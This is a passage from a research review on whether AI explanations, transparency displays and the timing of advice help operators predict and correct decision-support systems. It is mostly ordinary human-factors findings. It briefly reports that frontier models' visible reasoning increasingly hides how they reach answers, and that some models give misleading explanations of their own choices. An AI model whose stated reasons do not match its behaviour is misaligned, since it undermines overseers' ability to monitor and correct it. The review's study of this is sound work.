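Anchor's rule does not apply to a review without the word "bittersweet". LIME listed all three changed words among its five but gave them tiny weights. Removing them from the sum leaves an estimate of at least 0.83, so a careful reader would have predicted "positive" again. LIME also had no weight for "devoid", because the original review did not contain that word. The similar review came with no indication of which words made it similar. After seeing explanations, students predicted the switch in seven of 13 responses, and no method made them more accurate than they had been without an explanation.

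An explanation can be true without helping people predict the next output. Suppose System B labels a vessel a fishing boat and adds "because it was travelling at seven knots". The watch officer now knows the reason for that label, but not whether a vessel at nine knots would get the same one. She could work that out if the explanation were "because it was travelling at less than eight knots". To predict other outputs, she needs to know the condition under which the output would change, and many explanations omit it. Hase and Bansal similarly conclude that better methods must distinguish the factors that are sufficient for an output from those that are necessary.

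### What did the students gain?

The 32 students in Hase and Bansal's experiment gave over 2,100 responses in 39 sessions. Each session tested one explanation method on either the film-review classifier or the income classifier. Besides the three methods above, the experiment included a "decision boundary" method, which shows a few changes that would flip the output, and a combination of all four.

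The table gives the change in simulation accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw explanations. The first two columns divide the responses by classifier, and the last two divide the same responses by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
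| Similar cases | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these 20 figures, only LIME's 11-point gain on income records and the gain of nearly 10 points from similar cases in counterfactual simulation are statistically significant at the 5% level. Neither result is very secure, because chance would produce an average of one significant result in 20 even if no explanation had any effect. But the margins of error range from about eight to 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of five points.

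LIME probably did better on income records because every record has the same columns, such as education and occupation. A student who learns that education strongly affects the output can use this on the next record, while a weight for "bittersweet" helps only if the word appears again.

Similar cases helped only when students could see the explanation next to the changed input. In forward simulation, they had to remember what they had learned from 16 earlier examples, and some said this was difficult. An operator would have the same trouble predicting an output days after reading an explanation.

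The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons for an output. LIME and the combined explanations got the highest ratings, although the combination had no clear effect on predictions. Higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions. For film reviews, accuracy changed by somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points when the rating rose from 4 to 5. If analysts praise a system's explanations in a survey, that is therefore poor evidence that they can anticipate its outputs.

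### A model that people could predict but not correct

LIME and Anchor approximate complicated classifiers, but a simpler option is to use a model that people can understand directly and show them how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

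The model was a weighted sum of an apartment's features. For some participants it used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used eight features. In each group, half saw the weights and half saw only the result. The two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same estimates for all but one deliberately odd apartment, so only the presentation differed.

For each apartment, participants guessed the model's estimate (a forward simulation test), then saw it and gave their own. The researchers measured how far each guess was from the model's estimate.

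People who saw the weights of the two-feature model made the best predictions by a clear margin. But those who saw all eight weights did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. Adding eight terms in one's head is hard, and the display may have distracted them from learning from the examples.

On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, who would have done best to copy its estimates. Those who could predict it well did not do this any more than the others did. People who saw the simple model's weights ended up just as far from its estimates as people who saw only the results of the eight-feature model. The third experiment asked for an estimate before and after the model's advice and measured reliance as

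weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ and u₂ are the person's first and second estimates and *m* is the model's. The value is 0 for someone who ignores the model and 1 for someone who adopts its figure. Here too, the researchers found no meaningful difference between the two groups.

The model overvalued bathrooms, adding $350,000 for each one regardless of the number of bedrooms. The last apartment in the test was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to the estimate. Participants who had the model's help put the price higher than those who had no model. Surprisingly, those who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated estimate than those who couldn't, even though the weights showed why it was too high. The result was the same in the second experiment, which scaled prices down to typical American levels.

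Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra information kept people from noticing how strange the apartment was. Two results support this. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew there would be a model, and those who later saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants got a note pointing out that certain apartments were unusual, and among them the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

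Here again, better anticipation did not lead to better decisions. A participant who knew about the $350,000 could predict a very high estimate for the three-bathroom apartment, but to correct it she also had to know enough about apartments to notice that one-bedroom apartments rarely have three bathrooms and that this made the rule a bad one. An estate agent would probably have noticed, but the participants were not estate agents. Even so, a buyer of a decision-support system who has shown that operators can predict its output would still have to test whether they catch its errors.

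### Knowing what moves a system

Hase and Bansal's students studied only 16 examples before predicting, so perhaps they needed more practice. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave 173 online participants much more, about 90 minutes with classifiers that labelled hotel reviews genuine or fake. People can tell which reviews are fake only about 60% of the time, while the classifiers were right almost 90% of the time, so participants could not predict the labels well just by judging the reviews themselves.

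For each review, participants guessed the classifier's label and then tried to edit the text to lower the classifier's confidence or change its label. The screen showed the effect of each edit immediately. Participants made seven or eight edits to each of 30 reviews, so each person saw the classifier's response to around 225 different texts. Some groups also saw highlighted words or other explanations in 20 of the reviews, but nobody saw any in the ten test reviews.

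None of the explanations clearly improved simulation accuracy. Random guessing would have scored about 50%. For a classifier built on BERT, people without explanations guessed 57% of the labels correctly, and the groups with explanations scored between 56% and 61%. A second classifier only added up a weight for each word, but people who saw the weights still scored 54.5%, compared with 53% for those who didn't.

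Some explanations did make people better at changing the output. One group saw the 20 words most strongly associated with each label, which Arora and colleagues found by training a simple word-weight classifier to imitate the BERT one. On the test reviews, this group flipped the label 32% of the time, compared with 12% for people without explanations. They had learned which words made the classifier more likely to choose "fake", but not which label it would choose for a new review containing words that favoured each label. Similarly, an analyst might learn that reports of troop movements raise a warning system's score but still be unable to predict whether the next score will be high enough to trigger a warning.

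In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked people to predict an AI agent's moves and to describe the agent. The 124 participants, none of them computer science students, watched the agent play a simple strategy game and predicted 14 times which of four areas it would attack. After each prediction, they saw the agent's move and, depending on their group, a saliency map, a bar chart, both or neither. The saliency map marked the parts of the game that most affected the agent's calculations. The bar chart showed how many points the agent expected to gain or lose from each possible move, broken down by cause.

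At the end, people who had seen both explanations described the agent's method significantly better than people who had seen neither. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, discovered that the agent wrongly expected penalties for harming friendly units when it was attacking enemies. But success at predicting the agent varied greatly from one move to another, and Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that any group improved over the 14 predictions. A good description of how a system works in general may not be precise enough to predict what it will do in a particular case.

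Scoring predictions as simply right or wrong could hide some progress. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, point out that it gives the same score to someone who picks the agent's second choice and someone who picks its last. In a board game with 36 squares, a random guess is right less than 3% of the time, and even a well-informed player may seldom name the exact square. They propose giving partial credit based on how highly the agent itself ranked the guessed move. This could matter a great deal for systems with many possible outputs, but it cannot improve the results for hotel and film reviews, where there were only two labels and a wrong guess would earn no partial credit.

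### Do a language model's own reasons help?

Language models offer a different kind of explanation, written in ordinary sentences on request. In the best evidence on whether these explanations help people, Hong and Roth's volunteers became only two percentage points more accurate at predicting GPT-4's answers after seeing its explanations. That is about 14 more correct guesses out of 700, which could easily be chance, although Hong and Roth describe the improvement as consistent. Across the seven ways of changing a question, the effect ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of six.

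The volunteers' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. This combination is worrying because operators are likely to check fewer outputs when they feel sure of what the system will do.

The volunteers also wrote down how they had made each guess. Explanations helped when they gave a criterion that also applied to the new question. One explanation mentioned that American schools give free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer used this to predict the model's answer to a question about guaranteed lunches. Other explanations contained a convincing detail that was irrelevant to the next answer. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the model would class police work as dangerous. In such cases, people sometimes changed a correct guess to a wrong one.

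Results are more encouraging when models make the predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations from 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most cases were short profiles, such as a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might resign. Each profile was paired with another real profile that differed in at most two features. Five other models saw the first profile and its answer, then predicted the answer for the second, with and without the explanation.

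Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations raised simulation accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model wrote them. This closed 11% to 37% of the gap between accuracy without explanations and perfect prediction. The explanations closed far more of the gap for diabetes records (43%) than for moral dilemmas (6%).

These gains do not prove that the models were reporting their real reasons, because any sensible argument for the first answer might help a predictor guess the second. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The replacements helped slightly less; for the GPT-5 family, for example, the share of the gap closed fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The difference is consistent but small, since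 the replacements provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit in every family.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were what the paper calls highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered that the car should drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it answered that the car should swerve. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that the model would again choose driving on. Larger models produced fewer highly misleading explanations than the smallest ones, but the rate was still about 6% for the best models.

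Whether a model's own explanation helps more than feature weights depends on when the model writes it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared the two on 1,204 pairs of questions about short Wikipedia passages. Three small language models answered the questions, and a fourth model predicted their answers. Chain-of-thought reasoning, written before the answer, raised the share of exact predictions by 18 to 24 points. Naming the sentence in the passage that had most influenced the answer raised it by 10 to 17 points. Explanations written after the answer added only 3 to 4.5 points, and naming the most influential single words added almost nothing. Having a model turn the feature weights into a fluent sentence also helped little, with a gain of only about two points.

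Much of the benefit of chain-of-thought reasoning came from information about the passage that would help anyone answer the next question. Llama 3's reasoning raised prediction accuracy by 24 points for Llama 3's own answers and by an average of 18 points for the other two models' answers. In one case, the reasoning showed that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Eastern one, so a question about the Eastern office had no answer.

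Operators may also learn less from models' written reasoning in future. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reports that frontier models' visible reasoning now shows less of how they reach their answers. Gains measured on small, older models could therefore overstate what an operator would learn from a current model's written reasoning.

### Can a model stand in for the operator?

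Researchers use models as predictors mainly because testing people is slow and expensive. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 experimental configurations for about seven dollars, with a language model as the predictor. No study with human participants could compare so many explanation methods. The paper presents this as a way to find out which methods deserve a test with people, not as a replacement for such tests.

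*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, found two ways in which the results can mislead. Language models had to predict the labels that simpler classifiers would give to texts such as film reviews and short biographies. On several sets of texts, they scored above 70% after seeing only a description of the task and the names of the labels, with no explanations and no examples of the classifier's outputs.

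The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would have scored 50%. A predictor that scored 70% must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors. The predictors were apparently solving the task themselves and making some of the same mistakes. When a predictor can do this, its score shows little about the explanations. A human operator may not make the same mistakes as the system, and would then find them much harder to predict.

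One remedy is to replace the label names with "Class 1" and "Class 2", so that the predictor has to learn what each class means from the examples and explanations. But an explanation can then score well just by revealing the hidden names. As a test, Poché and colleagues included an explanation that stated only the class name, and it scored higher than all the real methods. They tested fairly small models that did not use extended reasoning, so stronger predictors might make better use of explanations. Mayne and colleagues' design also avoids part of the problem, since it measures improvement over the same predictor's performance without an explanation.

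It remains doubtful whether people would improve as much as the models did. In Hong and Roth's first study, explanations raised prediction accuracy by about 15 points for a stronger model and about 31 points for a weaker one, but by only two points for the volunteers, who saw a narrower set of explanations. Scoring may explain some of the difference, because the models first decided whether they could infer an answer, while the volunteers had to guess every time. But individual predictions also differed. On the questions that people also answered, the model's yes-or-no prediction matched theirs only about 60% of the time, and random guessing would give 50% agreement.

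A test in which a model makes the predictions can show that an explanation contains useful information. To find out whether the analyst with the border question can use that information in the time she has, researchers would have to ask analysts to predict the system's answers, first without its explanations and then with them.

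## Which displays help operators see what the system will do next?

Most of the explanations in those experiments described an output that people had already seen. Display transparency instead concerns what operators can see of the system while they work. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have tested it mainly with people who direct drones and other unmanned vehicles.

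The National Academies define transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system". Under predictability, they list the system's planned actions, the expected results, its ability to handle upcoming situations, and the uncertainty of its projections. But displaying this information doesn't guarantee that operators can anticipate what the system will do, and few experiments have tested whether they can.

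### Three levels of transparency

Many of these displays follow a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues developed for the US Army in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). They based it on a theory of situation awareness in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. The model similarly sorts the information on a screen into three levels. Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and proposed actions, Level 2 covers its reasoning, and Level 3 covers its predictions and how uncertain they are.

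Suppose the watch officer in the strait now has two drones, and a decision-support system recommends which one to send to inspect an unidentified vessel. Her screen might look like this, with each level adding to the one before.

| Level | What the screen adds |
|---|---|
| 1. What the system is doing | Task: inspect vessel 31. Recommendation: send Drone 2 by the northern route. |
| 2. Why | Speed counts for 70%, fuel for 20% and staying unseen for 10%. A headwind delays Drone 1 by six minutes. |
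| 3. What it expects to happen | Drone 2 arrives at 14:20 and returns with 18% of its fuel. Chance of a clear image: 80%. Effect of fog on the camera: uncertain. |

Level 3 helps the officer plan her afternoon, but it doesn't show which drone the system will recommend for vessel 32. The weights at Level 2 are more useful for predicting the recommendation, if she has time to compare the drones herself. In this model, projection means the system's forecast of events. A display that shows this forecast also helps the operator anticipate the system only if it includes the system's own next step, for example with the line "changes to Drone 1 if the northern wind exceeds 25 knots".

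Chen and colleagues did not think every screen needed all three levels, since an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. They also did not expect transparency to increase trust, because a clear view of an unreliable system should reduce it. They wanted operators to accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, which is what most later experiments measured.

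### Directing unmanned vehicles

In the best-known US Army experiment, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle with advice from an AI agent. According to the National Academies, showing the agent's reasoning as well as the basic information increased correct acceptance of its advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Also showing its uncertainty increased correct acceptance by another 2% and correct rejection by another 14%. Trust also rose, and participants did not report a higher workload.

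*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) describes two studies of displays based on the same model. Transparency again improved performance and did not necessarily increase workload. Trust rose with transparency up to a point, but not when the display also showed uncertainty. The National Academies also cite experiments in which adding the system's predictions improved situation awareness. This is closer to anticipation, because situation awareness includes some sense of what will happen next, but it covers the whole situation and not just the system's next output.

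Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run a long series of similar experiments. In one, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions. In each mission, a student had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles based on their travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. Conditions such as rain could change these figures. A decision-support system called the Recommender proposed one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

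For half of the missions, the screen showed only how much weight the Recommender gave to each factor. For the other half, it also showed how the Recommender scored both vehicles and which conditions it took into account. The table shows averages for all students. The row of correct decisions is calculated from the two rows above it.

| | Less transparent screen | More transparent screen |
|---|---|---|
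| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Correct decisions (calculated) | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Time per correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

With the more transparent screen, students made about four more correct decisions per hundred missions, nearly all because they accepted more of the right advice. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice and still accepted 27% of it, although the screen showed the mistakes behind it. For instance, if the Recommender had not accounted for rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from its chart.

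Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions of this kind, separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong from a general readiness to agree. If *H* is the share of right advice that people accept and *F* is the share of wrong advice they accept, then

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means that people are better at telling right advice from wrong, and a more negative c means that they agree more readily. With the more transparent screen, average d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15, while c fell from −0.25 to −0.39. Because students were better at spotting wrong advice but also readier to agree, they agreed with wrong advice about as often with either screen.

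The students had also practised on 20 missions without advice and got 83% right, about the same as with the Recommender and the less transparent screen. The comparison is rough, because practice came first and used different missions, but it suggests that the advice helped little unless students could see how the Recommender had reached it.

In another experiment in this series, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants learned before each block of missions how reliable the advice would be. Tatasciore and colleagues report that transparency helped people reject wrong advice when they knew reliability was low, but not when they knew it was high. People who expected good advice may not have looked closely at the evidence against it, which is a form of automation bias.

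The extra information may also help mainly by supporting the advice. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave some participants the information without a recommendation. These participants seemed to examine it more closely, but it improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation.

Reviews of the wider literature generally find that transparency helps operators. The National Academies cite a review of 15 studies by Christopher Wickens and colleagues, which found that transparency reduces the harm done when automation leaves operators out of touch with the task. Tatasciore and colleagues cite three other reviews, which associate transparency with more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or a higher workload. However, some experiments found no benefit, and in one, people with the more transparent display became worse at telling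 right advice from wrong. The National Academies also warn that the information on the displays varies widely from study to study, so it is hard to tell from a favourable average which items on a screen help.

Mercado and colleagues and the Australian group measured what people did with a recommendation after seeing it, along with speed, workload and trust. Neither group asked participants to predict what the system would recommend or whether it would be right. Spotting the missing rain symbol is valuable, but a student could do so without having been able to foresee the error.

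### Does it help to show how confident the system is?

A confidence display shows the operator how likely an output is to be right, but it usually appears with the output rather than before it. About half of the students in the 2024 Australian experiment also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The experimenters explained that these labels meant the advice was right 90% and 60% of the time. Those figures were accurate, but few operators will have a display so well calibrated.

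The confidence display made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust, though students did pay attention to it. They accepted 91% of the Recommender's right advice when the display showed high confidence, compared with 87% when it showed moderate confidence. But they also rejected less of the wrong advice at high confidence (64% compared with 74%), so the display mostly changed how readily they agreed.

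By those figures, students made the correct decision on about 88% of the high-confidence missions, where accepting all the advice unchecked would have scored 90%. On the other missions they scored about 82%, compared with 60% for accepting all the advice. An operator with several tasks could therefore have used the confidence display to save effort by checking only the doubtful recommendations. The students had little reason to do this because they had only one mission at a time.

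Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots received advice about ice forming on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability, but many rejected any advice with low confidence, even when it was right. Other researchers have found no benefit from showing confidence as a percentage or as odds. In older work that the National Academies cite, decisions took longer when the system's confidence was high, and the way the display presented confidence also affected decision time.

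Changing the format of advice can also affect how much of it people accept. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, reports two experiments in which online participants played film executives. An AI adviser recommended which films to make, expressing its confidence either in words ("likely") or as a number ("75-percent probability"). Hood gave some participants tips that made them feel expert and gave the others irrelevant ones. Participants who felt inexpert accepted more of the advice if its format had changed since the practice round. This result fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance in the first experiment, with 103 people, but the same pattern appeared in the second, with 157. A new operator might similarly accept more advice after a screen update, even if the advice is no better.

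A confidence display also cannot warn of weaknesses that the system fails to detect. The National Academies call for ways to show operators when a system is near the limits of what it can do, especially when the system can't detect those limits. In the strait, System A might assign the wrong label with 95% confidence to a vessel of a type it has never processed.

### Should operators choose how much to see?

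If people want different amounts of information, one solution is to let them choose. Hood tested this with people who worked in intelligence, giving them simulated advice from an AI agent.

In the first of these experiments, 75 imagery analysts counted four-door sedans in satellite images, and 47 finished. Some saw only the agent's count, while others saw a table of statistics for six models, with a count from each, and had to work out which model fitted best. Hood calls the table the more explainable format, although it didn't show why any particular car was counted. Analysts who used it were more accurate (average error 3.9 versus 6.1), but their counts were no closer to the agent's advice. The table may have improved accuracy by making them work harder.

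In the second experiment, 124 current and former business analysts and editors counted mistakes in written passages. Half could choose between the two formats, and about two-thirds of them chose the simple one. People who had no choice did worse with the simple format than with the table, while those who could choose did equally well with either. Hood concludes that having a choice may matter more for accuracy than the amount of explanation.

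The clearest effect was that more people finished the task when they had a choice, about 89% compared with 45%. This matters for an employer whose analysts ignore a tool they dislike, but it weakens the result on accuracy. More than half of the people without a choice dropped out, so Hood could no longer compare the two groups he had formed at random. The experiments also could not have measured whether people can anticipate the agent's advice. Hood drew that advice at random from a range around the correct count, so its errors had no pattern to learn.

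Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let groups of 73 and 88 students choose whether to see the more transparent screen for each mission in the vehicle task. They chose it on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although there was no penalty for doing so. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but not for those where a mistake would cost them more money. Some students never chose it.

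Letting students choose whether to use the more transparent screen did not make their use of the advice more accurate. But the screen brought no clear gain in accuracy in these two experiments even when students had to use it, so there was little benefit for choice to increase. When the researchers combined these results with their earlier ones, transparency still had a benefit for accuracy, speed, workload and trust. The case for choice is weaker and depends mainly on Hood's finding that people with a choice keep working. To choose well, an operator would also have to know when she needs more information, which requires some ability to anticipate where the system will fail.

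### Displays tested against people's forecasts

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, asked people what a machine would do next. The machine was a software robot in the video game Minecraft that gathered materials while a human player built a house. In the first of two experiments, 48 participants watched recorded play in three sessions of about ten minutes each. In one session they saw no information about the robot's rules. In another they saw a short status phrase giving the result of those rules, and in the other they saw a decision tree, a branching diagram of the rules.

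Every two minutes, the researchers stopped the game and asked multiple-choice questions about the current situation, how the robot made decisions, and what it would do. The last group covered the robot's next action, its action if the situation were different, and what would have to change for it to do something more helpful, so it included both forward and counterfactual simulation.

Both displays improved people's understanding of how the robot made decisions, but only the decision tree made them significantly better at answering questions about what it would do. Neither display improved their knowledge of the current situation, which they could already see from the game.

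This fits the results on explanations. Many explanations failed because they omitted the condition under which the output would change, and a status phrase such as "collecting wood" omits it too. A tree might show that the robot collects wood when the chest holds fewer than ten planks and mines stone otherwise, so anyone who knows what is in the chest can work out the next action. The experiment is good evidence that a display can improve anticipation, but the conditions were easy. The researchers wrote the robot's rules by hand, and each tree had only four possible endings. They regard these rules as a stand-in for rules of the same form that a model would learn from data. A large neural network contains no such tree, and a simple tree that imitates the network will sometimes predict its output incorrectly.

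A language model's behaviour also depends on the instructions its user writes. An analyst who tells a model to be sceptical of official statements, for example, may want to know how this will affect its summaries. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) studied how well people foresee such effects. They asked 80 online participants to write instructions for a chatbot to provide emotional support. Before using it, participants rated from 0 to 10 how strongly it would show each of eight traits, such as empathy, formality and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree).

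The researchers compared these forecasts with measurements taken inside the model. For each trait, they had the model answer questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to show its opposite. Subtracting the average internal activity in the second case from that in the first gave a direction, **b**, that represents the trait. If **a** is the model's internal activity at the end of a participant's instructions, the score is

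s = (**a** · **b**) / ‖**b**‖

This measures how far the activity points in the direction of the trait. The researchers then put the scores on a common scale and treated the two ends of each trait, such as honest and sycophantic, separately.

Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed. They expected the chatbot to be more honest, encouraging and funny than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic and serious. Still, people who predicted more empathy tended to have written instructions that scored higher for empathy, with a correlation of 0.68. Participants had a fair idea of which instructions would produce more of a trait, but they misjudged the amount.

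Even that conclusion is uncertain. The scores came from the model's internal activity, not from what the chatbot wrote to the participants. In the researchers' checks, the scores were good at tracking instructions to be more or less empathetic but poor at tracking instructions about hallucination, the tendency to make things up. It is also unclear which score should correspond to a rating of 7 out of 10, and Karny and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion may have exaggerated the errors.

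After making their forecasts, 42 of the participants saw a circular chart of the scores, and the others saw only definitions of the traits. Nobody repeated their forecasts after seeing the chart, so the experiment does not show whether it improved them. At the end, the two groups were equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They had also revised their instructions about equally often and produced chatbots with similar scores.

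Participants still rated the chart's helpfulness at almost 6 out of 7, and they trusted their chatbots slightly more than the other group did (5.6 compared with 5.1). The chart may not have caused this difference, because trust changed by a similar amount from before to after the conversation in both groups. One participant described the kind of warning that such a display is meant to provide. They had asked for honesty, saw in the chart that honesty was not a priority, and then received false information from the chatbot.

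### What does the extra information cost?

Participants who watched the Minecraft robot had no other task. In Paleja and colleagues' second experiment, 30 people instead had to work with the robot to build a house as quickly as possible, using 89 pieces of eight types. All had at least 20 hours' experience of the game. They first built the house alone, and the researchers classed 17 of them as experts and 13 as novices by their speed.

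Novices finished faster with the status phrases than with no information. The decision tree did not help them, although it was the only display that had helped people predict the robot in the first experiment. Experts were slower with either kind of information than with none. They were also slower when the display included the robot's guesses about what they were doing than when it showed only the robot's own rules.

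Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already anticipate a cooperative robot well enough, so reading the decision tree that showed its rules only took time away from building. The groups were small, and the researchers formed them after noticing two clusters in the building times, so the contrast between them needs to be replicated. The researchers also measured building time rather than anticipation in this experiment, so the experts may have predicted the robot better with the tree and still lost more time than they gained.

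This seems to conflict with the vehicle experiments, in which transparency reduced the time taken or left it unchanged. One likely reason is that the charts in the Australian task saved the student from having to adjust each vehicle's figures for rain and other conditions herself, while the decision tree in Minecraft did none of the building for the player. Chen and colleagues expected extra information to increase workload, but thought that a system could offset some of the increase by doing complex calculations for the operator.

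The students also had only one task at a time. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* cites earlier experiments in which transparency did not make up for the accuracy lost to severe time pressure or a second task. An operator in a crisis is likely to face both. The National Academies say that too much information can harm some people's performance, as it did when participants in the apartment experiment saw eight weights at once. They also report disagreement about whether operators can use such information under pressure at all, or should instead get it before or after the task.

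If the explanation has to be on the screen during the task, an officer operating two drones probably needs less than a full three-level display provides. She can read one line in a few seconds, and a line stating the condition that would change the recommendation gives her the information that made the decision tree useful for prediction. A fair test of that line would have her predict recommendations while also answering the radio.

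## Does it matter when the output appears?

A system can give the watch officer the same recommendation before she has looked at a vessel or after she has made up her mind about it. Its designer can also make it pause before it answers, announce its next step, and explain its workings before, during or after her watch. These four choices are separate, but one design can combine several. For instance, a pause also gives her time to reach her own judgement.

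Each choice could affect anticipation differently. An officer who sees the output immediately has no time to form an expectation of it, and a pause gives her some. If she makes her own judgement first, she can notice where the system's output differs and may learn its patterns. An announcement tells her something she would otherwise have to predict, and an explanation can help her predict only later outputs. Most of this is inference, because nearly all the experiments on timing measured decision accuracy or reliance on advice, not whether people could predict an output.

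### Should the operator decide before seeing the advice?

The usual worry about early advice is anchoring, which means staying close to the first answer one sees. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested for it with 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's results along with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a first reading before seeing the results, and could then revise it.

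Radiologists who saw the flags immediately marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% for those who read the X-ray first. With so few radiologists, that difference met the study's 10% threshold for statistical significance but not the usual 5%. Findings close to the 60% cut-off give better evidence, because the AI's confidence was nearly the same on either side of it and only the flag differed. Radiologists who saw the flags immediately marked 48% of the findings just above the cut-off and 20% of those just below. For those who read the X-ray first, the figures were 40% and 25%, so the flag influenced them less.

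Reading the X-ray before seeing the AI's flags made the radiologists more independent but no more accurate. They were right on 90% of findings, compared with 91% for the group that saw the flags immediately and 94% for the AI alone. These overall figures are a poor measure of skill because only about 7% of the findings were present, so marking everything absent would have scored 93%. On the findings where experts were most likely to agree, the group that saw the flags immediately did slightly better when the AI was right (96% compared with 94%) and slightly worse when it was wrong (62% compared with 66%).

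Recording a first reading took no extra time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the radiologists who recorded one then changed only 70 of their 10,560 readings, and they found the AI less useful than the other group did. Each of them could compare 1,320 of their own readings with the AI's, which might have taught them where it tends to differ from them. The study measured agreement, accuracy and time, so it cannot show whether they learned this.

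Results are more favourable to deciding first when people are working outside their own profession. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the cases. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues call these designs "cognitive forcing" because they are meant to make people think.

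The analysis covered 199 people. When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, participants who saw its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. Participants given the forcing designs followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. People with no AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so even participants who were made to think probably did much worse than they would have alone.

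The forcing designs made no difference to overall accuracy (57% right, compared with 56%), so participants must have lost about as much on the AI's good advice as they gained on its bad advice. By calculation, they were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment cannot show whether deciding first works better than waiting.

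Another option is never to show the operator the advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues (2026) compared showing people AI advice with having a person and an AI judge each case separately. If the two agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person decides. Separate judgment did better in all ten datasets, which included medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation. Berger and colleagues attribute the result to people's difficulty in telling right advice from wrong. With this method, nobody has to anticipate the AI's output, but it requires a second person and doesn't catch mistakes that the first person and the AI share.

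### What changes under time pressure?

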